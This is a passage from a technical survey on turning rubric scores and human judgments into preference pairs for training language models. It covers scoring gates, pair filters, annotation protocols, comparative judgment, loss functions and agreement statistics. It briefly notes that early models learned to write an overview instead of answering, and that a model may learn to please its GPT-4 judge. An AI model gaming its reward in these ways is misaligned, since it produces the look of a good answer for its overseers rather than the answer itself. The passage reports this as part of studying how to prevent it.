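On the marbles question, the model trained only on scored pairs output an incorrect possible explanation, that the pupil had simplified 6/8 to 1/2. After training on the mismatched pairs as well, the model output the possible explanation that the pupil had worked out 8/4 = 2, which fits the answer "twice as many".

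GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4 scores highly. The researchers checked 80 messages by hand. GPT-4 matched the human verdicts 76% of the time, averaged over the five criteria, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.56. The human annotators rejected about a fifth of the messages that GPT-4 passed as correct, and those messages could still be the preferred message in a pair. No pupils took part, so the study can't show whether the higher-scoring messages helped anyone learn.

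### How the scoring rule decides the label

The same verdicts can produce opposite labels under different formulas. In the question about writing 36 hours as a fraction of a week, the right answer is 3/14 and the pupil stopped at 18/84. Consider three messages:

- The short message from the study, that the pupil has simplified "but not fully". It lacks only a suggestion and encouragement.
- A warm message that identifies the error and suggests dividing both numbers by 6, but puts the number of hours in a week at 186 instead of 168. It meets every criterion except correctness.
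- A warm and correct message that identifies the error, suggests dividing by 6, and adds that the result is 3/14. It fails only the criterion on revealing the answer.

| Message | Plain average | Correctness as a gate | Correctness and not revealing as gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm, with a false figure | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, gives the answer away | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

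With a plain average, the message with the false figure scores 0.8 and the short one scores 0.6, so the message with the false figure is preferred. The gate on correctness lowers its score to 0, so the short message is preferred instead.

The gate doesn't affect the message that gives the answer away, so that message still beats the short one, and the pair trains the model towards feedback that does the pupil's work. This may have happened to a small extent in the study, where the share of messages that kept the answer hidden fell from 98% after supervised training to 93% after DPO on scored pairs.

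If revealing the answer is also a gate, the short message is preferred in both of its pairs. But the other two messages now tie at zero, so no pair trains the model to prefer a correct message that reveals the answer over a false one. Each additional gate creates more ties like this.

A larger weight can avoid the tie. Suppose "does not reveal the answer" counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, and only correctness is a gate. The short message then scores 5/7 (0.71), the message that gives the answer away scores 4/7 (0.57), and the false one scores 0. All three pairs are kept, and most teachers would probably accept the order.

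### Which pairs to keep

Scarlatos and colleagues kept every pair with unequal scores. This uses the most data, but it gives a difference of one criterion the same weight as a difference of five, and a single misjudged criterion can reverse the preference in a close pair. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from at most 6 with four answers to up to 496 with 32.

The rules below give different results for the same four answers, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4.

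| Rule | Pairs kept | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All unequal scores | 5 | Drops only the tie |
| Best against worst | 1 or 2, depending on how it treats ties | Ignores the 0.8 answer |
| Score gap of at least 0.3 | 4 | Drops 1.0 against 0.8 |
| Gap of at least 0.3, winner at least 0.9 | 2 | Also stops the 0.8 answer from winning |
| Large gap on one criterion | Can't be worked out from the totals | May keep pairs with close totals |

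*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. A judge model scored each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the program kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. When several answers tied for last place, the program could use two of them as rejected answers. The judge did not score separate criteria, but the same rule works for rubric totals.

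A minimum gap between the two scores protects against noise in the judging, and a minimum score for the winner excludes pairs in which both answers are bad. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applies both filters to safety training so that the model doesn't learn to imitate an answer that is merely less harmful than another. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, averages four criterion scores and drops pairs in which both answers are poor. If at least one answer scores 900 or more, the two must differ by at least 200 points.

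A high total can also hide a serious failure. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that scores 5 out of 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning carries 30% of the weight, the total is 3.8, which passes a cut-off of 3.5. Ding therefore sets a separate minimum for each criterion. These minimums work like gates, except that failing one removes the answer from the data instead of giving it a score of zero.

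Ding applies the minimums to both answers in a pair, so even the loser is acceptable on every criterion. Yu and colleagues require the winner to meet the essential criteria, with at most one only partly met, and the loser to fail an essential criterion outright or only partly meet at least two. Their pairs therefore give the model examples of serious mistakes, while Ding's give it examples of differences between adequate answers. Neither study compared the two approaches directly.

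Yu and colleagues did compare several other rules. Their full method requires a gap of at least 5 points, keeps the four pairs with the largest gaps for each prompt, and uses no answer more than twice. They changed one rule at a time and measured the trained model on their own test of image understanding:

| Pairing rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, largest gaps | 61.01 |
| Random choice among pairs with a sufficient gap | 60.76 |
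| Smallest sufficient gaps | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing an answer | 59.34 |
| No rule about essential criteria | 58.36 |

Choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps instead of random pairs made almost no difference once every pair had a gap of at least 5 points. The rule about essential criteria, which acts as a gate, mattered most.

### A large gap on one criterion

Two answers can have similar totals and still differ sharply on one criterion. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for such pairs. It starts with 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and a language model writes a checklist for each one. The model first sees several answers of varying quality and lists the ways in which they could fail, then gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. The rest of the method works as follows:

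1. The model in training writes two answers to the request.
2. A larger judge model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the program takes the average.
3. If a computer program can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the result counts as 0 or 100, and the method averages it with the judge's score.
4. The item scores are combined into an average, weighted by importance.
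5. The method keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.
6. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the winner.

Every checklist also includes one general item that requires the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. This item has the maximum importance. The researchers added it because early models sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

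A judge model and a program together can catch errors that either would miss alone. In one example, the request was to translate an English greeting into Spanish, and the answer jumbled several languages together. A program passed the answer and a judge model without a checklist gave it 100 points, but the judge model with the checklist gave it 0.

However, the method chooses pairs by one quantity and labels them by another, and the two can conflict. Suppose a tenant asks for a short summary of a lease, and the checklist has three items of equal importance:

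| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States the notice period | 95 | 20 |
| Is concise | 40 | 90 |
| Uses plain language | 50 | 90 |
| Average | 61.7 | 66.7 |

This pair enters the data because the two answers differ by 75 points on the notice period. But B has the higher average, so B is labelled the preferred answer even though it omits the notice period. A developer could avoid this by requiring the preferred answer to score higher on the item with the largest difference.

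Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, build such a requirement into their method. They start from one criterion, such as "cites primary sources", and generate prompts for which it should matter. Several models together write 20 answers to each prompt. A judge model scores every answer twice from 1 to 10, once on the criterion and once on overall quality without seeing the criterion. The preferred answer in each pair must score higher on both.

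They keep a prompt only if the answers that meet the criterion also tend to get higher scores for overall quality. They then compute a ratio for each pair:

$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

$\Delta_A$ is the gap on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in overall quality. If two answers differ by 5 points on the criterion and 3 in overall quality, the ratio is 1 and the program keeps the pair. If they differ by 3 on the criterion and 6 in overall quality, the ratio is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6, so the program drops the pair. In that case, much of the difference in quality probably comes from something other than the criterion.

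The ratio is only a rough guide. It equals 1 whenever the gap on the criterion is at least as large as the overall gap, even if the winner is also longer and better written. The same model gives both scores, so a bias towards long answers could affect both.

Wang and colleagues tested the filters on a Chinese legal benchmark. Their starting model scored 41.29. Training on randomly labelled pairs from the same answers lowered the score to 33.39, while the full method raised it to 47.89. Without the ratio and the check on prompts, the score was still 46.21, so most of the gain on legal questions came from correctly identifying the better answer in each pair. Those two filters mattered more on an instruction-following test, where removing both lowered the score from 35.00 to 28.67. Each figure comes from a single training run.

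### Repeated judgments and human checks

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answer, so many projects run it more than once. Yu and colleagues run the judge three times and take the median for each criterion. If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the average is 0.67, so only the average reflects the differing verdict. The choice may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues replaced the median of three scores with the average, their model's legal score fell only from 47.89 to 47.55.

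Repeated scoring takes a lot of computing time. For the checklist method, judging took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors when the judge scored each item 25 times, and 40 hours when it scored each item 5 times. Scoring five times worked about as well on two tests but gave less consistent gains on a third, especially for requirements about content and situation. Repetition also can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, as GPT-4 might with the jacket question.

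Those errors can only be found by human review. Xie and colleagues had an annotator judge 100 answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The annotator's verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and favored the same answer in 48 of 50 pairs. Pairs can be more reliable than the verdicts used to create them because an error on a minor criterion often doesn't change which answer scores higher. The sample excluded pairs that GPT-4o had scored as ties, and close pairs would probably show more disagreement.

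A random sample can also give a misleading picture of the judge. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a model that had to solve maths problems and put the final answer in a box. After DPO, the share of its answers with a box rose from 42% to 98%. Nearly all the remaining failures were mathematical, and a format checker can't detect those. A measure of how well the checker's score separated successful answers from failures therefore fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than chance, even though the checker was still 99.5% accurate on answers without a box.

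The researchers therefore recommend testing a checker on answers that fail its criterion and keeping some of those answers in its retraining data. In later rounds of pairing, once nearly every answer meets a criterion, few new pairs differ on it, so training on them does little to keep the model meeting it.

### What the pairs leave out

A developer who keeps only the preference pairs can't recover the verdicts behind them. With the five maths criteria, two messages receive ten yes/no verdicts, which can come out in 1,024 ways. Under the formula with the correctness gate, the first message wins in 349 of these, the second wins in 349, and the two tie in 326. A label that names the first message as the winner is therefore consistent with 349 sets of verdicts. In one, the first message meets every criterion and the second is incorrect. In another, both are correct and only the first is encouraging.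 DPO uses the same label in both cases, although some training methods also use the size of the gap between the scores.

Storing the verdicts alongside the pairs is therefore useful, because a developer who later decides that revealing the answer should be a gate can recompute every label in seconds. Without the verdicts, the judge would have to reread every message.

Scoring answers separately can also take fewer judgments than comparing them directly. Scoring 32 answers takes 32 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 496. Each scoring covers a whole rubric, though, so the time saved is proportionally smaller.

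Yu and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method to be that the verdicts help choose the pairs but are not passed to the model during training. They suggest using the rubric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

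## How should raters be asked to judge?

A developer can derive preference pairs from rubric scores or ask raters directly which of two answers is better. Either way, the result depends on the annotation protocol, which specifies what raters see, which questions they answer and how the project combines their replies.

### The choices in an annotation protocol

Three collections of human judgments show how much protocols differ. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) contains preferences between chatbot answers to general requests. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whether answers in 47 language varieties read like a native speaker's. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang and colleagues), lawyers judged legal work.

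| Choice | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *MENLO* | *JudgmentBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters per pair | 3 to 5 | At least 3 | Usually 1, since lawyers saw different versions of each answer |
| What raters record | A score for each answer, then a preference and its strength | A score from 1 to 5 for each of two answers shown together | Rubric points or a preference, depending on the task |
| Ties | Not allowed in preferences | Allowed | Not allowed in preferences |
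| Combining judgments | Average of the three closest | Majority vote | A Bradley-Terry model for preferences, an average for rubric scores |

Using one rater per pair lets a developer label the most pairs on a given budget, but the developer can't tell a considered choice from a careless mistake. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. In practice the gain is smaller, because raters who share a misconception make the same mistakes.

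A project with several raters per pair also needs a rule for handling disagreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues have raters score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without the option of 0. They keep the three scores closest to one another, drop the pair if those scores span more than 2 points, and otherwise round their average. If four raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. They dropped 10% of the pairs this way. They also left out of training another 22% whose average rounded to 0, as happens with scores of −1, −1 and 1.

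The alternative is adjudication, in which a more experienced rater settles the disagreement. This takes expert time, but it keeps difficult pairs that a filter would remove. *MENLO* uses a partial version, in which one or two trained experts per language judged some of the answers themselves, and the researchers used the experts' scores as the reference where available.

Training raters on shared examples reveals differences in how they read the instructions before those differences affect the data. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, held a training day on which teachers and examiners compared essays from a set of 60, none of which appeared in the main study, and discussed the results. *MENLO* also used screening tests to exclude unreliable raters.

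Raters also need to know how to weigh one quality against another. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rank instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also cover awkward cases such as questions with a false premise, where raters should prefer the answer that challenges the premise. This rule would have settled the problem with the "immulcifiers" in the boric acid question.

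The order of the answers should be random, because raters may favour one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The answer they read last may have made the stronger impression, or better models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order separately for each rater would rule out the latter explanation.

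Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences. Yang and colleagues likewise told their raters, who were lawyers, to choose even if it felt like a coin toss. With several raters, these random choices tend to cancel out, but with one rater per pair they look the same as real preferences.

If raters can declare ties, comparing rubric scores with their choices requires a rule for when two scores count as tied. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, which it sets so that scores tie about as often as raters declare ties. If raters call 20% of pairs equal, the 20% of pairs with the smallest score gaps count as ties.

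A separate option for "neither response is valid" keeps the less bad of two failures from being used as an example of a good answer. A minimum score for the winner serves the same purpose in rubric-derived pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 40,000 pairs, excludes any pair for which even one rater chose the "neither" option.

Raters can also record how strong their preference is. Without definitions, "better" and "much better" depend on temperament, so the *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines tie each level to a kind of difference:

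- "Slightly better" means that the answers are equal in correctness and in following the instructions, and differ only in minor points of clarity or format.
- "Better" means that one answer is clearly superior but the other is still appropriate.
- "Much better" applies, for example, when one answer is correct and the other isn't.

Even when the scale is defined, groups of raters may use it differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from one supplier mostly chose "better", while raters from another, who judged the non-English answers, tended to choose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the answers to them closer in quality.

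Written reasons help a developer find misunderstandings, but they take time and may change the judgment. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required 10 to 50 words for each choice. Whitehouse and Pollitt allowed at most a sentence, because they thought a considered comment would interfere with an overall judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also let raters check facts on the internet but banned language model tools, which could otherwise have supplied the judgment.

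### The case for comparing two answers

Most of these choices arise whether raters score answers separately or compare them. The case for comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that people give different verdicts on the same two items on different occasions. A handwriting sample has a typical quality in a reader's eyes, but the impression it makes fluctuates around that level. Thurstone's law connects these fluctuations to the share of comparisons that an item wins:

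$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical qualities of the two items, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much impressions of each item fluctuate. The correlation $r$ measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. $x_{12}$ is the share of comparisons that item 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

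Comparison might help because a rater's impressions of two answers can be correlated. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit in both, so the mood has little effect on which one seems better. Suppose the true difference in quality is 1 and each impression fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions are independent, as they might be when a rater scores the answers on different days, the better answer makes the stronger impression 76% of the time. If a shared mood gives the impressions a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 84%.

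Seeing two samples together can also distort judgment, because an unusually good one may make the other look worse than it would alone. This lowers the correlation between the judgments of the two samples. Thurstone thought the effect was slight for complex work such as handwriting. His law of comparative judgment also assumes that a group of judges isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features.

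Whitehouse and Pollitt add that comparison cancels out differences in strictness between judges. This matters a lot in an exam, where different examiners mark different scripts. It matters less for preference pairs, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still rank two answers the same way if each scores both. Comparison therefore has a clear advantage over scoring only if different raters score the two answers, or if one rater's standards change between the two scores.

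In one study, 23 judges compared essays by 564 geography students on whether soft engineering manages river floods better than hard engineering. The judges read two official statements about the aims of the subject and, without a mark scheme, decided which essay in each pair showed more of the qualities set out in those statements. Comparing every essay with every other would have taken 158,766 judgments, but each judge made only about 150, for a total of roughly 3,450. A program first paired essays at random, then paired those with equal numbers of wins, and later paired those of similar estimated quality, since comparing an excellent essay with a very poor one adds little information.

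The resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. This means the judges' choices fitted a single ranking, but that ranking could still be wrong. Whitehouse and Pollitt acknowledge that overall judgments lack visible criteria, whereas teachers and students can read a mark scheme to see what earns credit.

Some formats fall between scoring and comparing. In *MENLO*, raters see two answers side by side but score each one. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), they judge several translations of the same text at once, and the researchers record the raters' speed and how closely they agree with one another and with their own earlier scores. Direct tests of one format against another are fairly new. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), researchers had used side-by-side judgments of generated text for years without systematically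 comparing them with judgments of single items.

### Lawyers try both methods

*JudgmentBench* made such a comparison with expert raters. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience and chose 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, such as outlining a reply brief or explaining when a warrant expires. When scoring, the lawyers used the rubrics that came with the tasks.

To test which method better identifies good work, the researchers needed a quality ranking that didn't depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts differed only in the level specified for depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 answers per level for each task.

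For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one at each level, without being told which was which. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, and the method alternated from task to task. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their field but could not skip a method, so nobody could avoid the slower one. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
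|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of judgments favouring the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts a task's three levels in the intended order and −1 when it reverses them. Comparison looks much better on this measure than in the second row because the correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task. A single comparison favoured the higher level only about two times in three, but each task had about 17 judgments per pair of levels. If 17 independent judgments are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right more than nine times in ten.

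The second row is usually more relevant for preference data, because few projects can afford 17 experts per pair. In that row, the advantage is about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). If a developer used single comparisons as labels, a third of them would still contradict the intended order.

Comparing every pair of answers stops saving time as the number of answers per prompt grows. At these median speeds, six answers take about 28 minutes to score and 29 minutes to compare in all 15 pairs, and scoring is faster when there are more than six. A developer can keep the time saving by comparing only some of the pairs, as Whitehouse and Pollitt did.

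Most criteria in the rubrics didn't separate the levels. When an excellent and an intermediate answer were scored on the same positive criterion, they earned equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores still varied widely, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the intended order.

Penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rankings but a large difference to those of GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues also used as a judge model. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. This left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. All eight judge models they tried favoured the higher-level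 answer more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with the rubric.

### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent answers were also longer. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, far more often than the lawyers' own choices did. The lawyers might have been recognising better analysis, which takes more words, or favouring length itself.

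To investigate, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge again. They kept the excellent answer from each original pair and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than it. Over 300 judgments, the share favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers then split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

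$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time.

The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share left after removing length. It also assumes that reversing the lengths changes nothing else, but a longer version of an intermediate answer may also contain more useful analysis. The follow-up covered only comparisons, so it doesn't show how reversing the lengths would affect rubric scores. Even so, 57% is not far above the 54.2% that the rubrics achieved, and it would be unwise to assume that comparison keeps its whole advantage when answers have similar lengths.

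The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences the prompts created. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 of them concerned one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether points are present gives little credit for handling ambiguity well. So these lawyers recovered the intended order better by comparing than by using these rubrics, but other rubrics might have done better.

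The intended order is also open to question. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience favoured the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more did so in 56%. The most senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or had a different idea of good work from the one in the prompts. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas an ordinary legal memo may be thorough but unclear. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge answers with mixed qualities, comparison still did better, by 58% to 45%, but they didn't repeat that test with lawyers.

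### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is an earlier test on less specialised material. Its raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which they preferred and by how much. With both kinds of judgment, researchers can check whether the preferences add anything to the scores.

Helpfulness scores and direct preferences mostly agree. The difference in helpfulness between two answers correlates at 0.90 with the strength and direction of raters' preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to capture these differences, so preference pairs derived from the scores would miss them.

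Some of these preferences may reflect only length, however. The guidelines told raters to choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise equal. If all the raters followed this rule, they would consistently prefer one of two equally good answers. The published figures don't separate these cases from real differences in quality.

In early trials, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs derived from the ratings. They describe the results as "comparatively lackluster" but give no scores. They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations from people who rank them.

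Ratings can still be good training data. A reward model can learn to predict them directly, without pairs. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, a model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then the preferences raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

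### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats slight and strong preferences the same. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared it with two losses that also use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the table, $d$ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The example uses $d = 1.5$ and $m = 3$, and the last two columns give RewardBench scores.

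| Loss | Formula | Example | Preferences only | Ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.20 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ | 1.70 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.60 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin loss requires a larger gap in reward when the preference is stronger. In the example, the model already ranks the answers correctly, but the loss stays high because the gap of 1.5 is only half the margin. The scaled loss doesn't require the gap to reach any particular size. It multiplies the regular loss by the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the data. The scaled loss did best in both columns.

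The differences are small, and RewardBench is no longer a good test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues stopped using it because the best reward models already scored above 95% and because the formatting in parts of it revealed the right answer. The choice of loss mattered even less when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same three formulas in DPO. The resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests.

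Both strength-based losses assume that raters' strength ratings are meaningful. If a strong preference is no more dependable than a slight one, the scaled loss mainly gives extra weight to raters who tend to state strong preferences. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the strength that some raters stated predicted another rater's choice. They left out one rater's judgment at a time from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They then checked whether the omitted rater agreed whenever the remaining raters all favoured the same answer.

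When the other raters' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, the held-out rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time. Above 1.5, the held-out rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger preferences are more reproducible. They add that this doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal or that strength can be used to measure confidence.

Even the main conclusion is doubtful, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues had already removed every pair whose three closest judgments differed by more than 2 points. If two raters chose 1 and 2 and a third chose −1, for example, the last two judgments would be 3 points apart, and the pair would have been removed before the audit. A dissenting judgment could remain only if all three raters had chosen "slightly better", so the perfect agreement at higher strengths follows from the filter. Repeating the audit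 on the unfiltered judgments would test the conclusion properly.

### Written criteria for judge models

*MENLO* shows how the choice of format affects judge models. The researchers gave eight models the same answers, singly or in pairs, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. They used the scores to work out which answer each model preferred, or whether it scored them equally, and compared the result with the human raters' scores.

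Every model matched the human outcome more often when it scored two answers side by side than when it scored them singly. For GPT-4.1, the match rate was 59.2% of pairs side by side and 41.7% singly. Adding three scored examples to the single-answer instructions raised the lower figure only to 44.0%. The test may favour the paired format somewhat, because the human raters had also seen the answers in pairs.

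These figures are for instructions that included a detailed rubric describing each of the five levels. Whitehouse and colleagues also ran the models with only the names of the levels. They measured how well model scores matched human scores using macro-F1, which weights the five levels equally. The detailed rubric raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points when models scored answers one at a time, but by only about 1 point when they scored them in pairs. For picking the preferred answer, the gains were 2.5 points with single scoring and about 1 point with paired scoring.

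A second answer apparently serves part of a rubric's purpose, since it gives the judge something to compare the first with. So writing detailed rubric levels helps a developer more when answers have to be scored one at a time than when they can be shown in pairs. This holds for judge models and for qualities such as tone and fluency. It may not hold for medicine or law, where a judge who doesn't know the safe dose or the binding decision can't get it from a second answer.

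### What a rubric still offers

A reviewer can use criterion verdicts to trace a wrong label to its cause. Suppose a rater prefers the sodium bicarbonate answer that recommends the full 780 mEq. The reviewer can see from the verdicts whether the rater missed the dangerous dose or noticed it and gave more weight to the calculation. If the rater missed it, the reviewer can search for other answers with the same error and correct those labels too.

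Free-text reasons are a partial substitute, but they are hard to count and haven't proved useful for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models that learned to write out the raters' reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models that learned only to name the better answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that the reasons followed no fixed structure and covered only about 6,600 general requests.

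Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having raters use the rubric to guide their comparisons instead of to add up points. On the bicarbonate question, a rater could first mark whether each answer recommends an unsafe dose, and then choose the better answer overall. The choice could still reflect qualities missing from the rubric, and the marks would let a reviewer find every pair in which the rater chose the unsafe answer. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement on the *JudgmentBench* tasks, where each lawyer used only one method per task.

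## What do agreement statistics show about preference labels?

When several raters judge the same answers, a developer can measure how often they agree. Researchers usually report a single number, but different agreement statistics can give very different figures for the same judgments. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images, and pairs of them chose the same label 57.6% of the time on average. Their agreement was 0.53 by one standard statistic and 0.35 by another.

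### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither rater reads the answers. If each marks a criterion as "met" for a random 90% of answers, both will say "met" on 81% of answers and "not met" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

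$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater gave each verdict as many times as they actually did but assigned the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers on one criterion and agree on 90 of them. Kappa then depends on how common each verdict is:

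| | Verdicts evenly split | 90% of verdicts are "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "not met" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The first kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 and the second is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18. The drop reflects a real difference between the two cases, though statisticians disagree about whether it is a flaw in kappa. When verdicts are evenly split, each rater fails 50 answers, and the other also fails 45 of them. In the second case, each rater fails 10 answers, and the other also fails only 5 of them. This matters for preference data because, when nearly every answer meets a criterion, the few failures determine which pairs the criterion affects.

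*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which 46 paid annotators graded documents that search systems had returned. One question was whether a document fully resolved the search on its own, and only 11.8% of the answers were "yes". Kappa was 0.411 for these answers, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that assumes less chance agreement when one verdict dominates, was 0.846.

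These figures imply a raw agreement of about 88%. They also imply that when one annotator said "no", a second agreed about 93% of the time, but when one said "yes", a second agreed only about 48% of the time. A developer who plans to reward documents for a "yes" needs that last figure, and neither kappa nor AC1 shows it directly.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw agreement next to kappa for safety criteria where almost every verdict is the same. Reporting both at least makes such cases visible.

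### Levels and total scores

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 as being as serious as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater puts at level $i$ and the second at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one. For the image labels, 0.53 is a quadratic-weighted kappa, while the 0.35 figure weights all disagreements equally. The gap suggests that the four people mostly differed by small steps.

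Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

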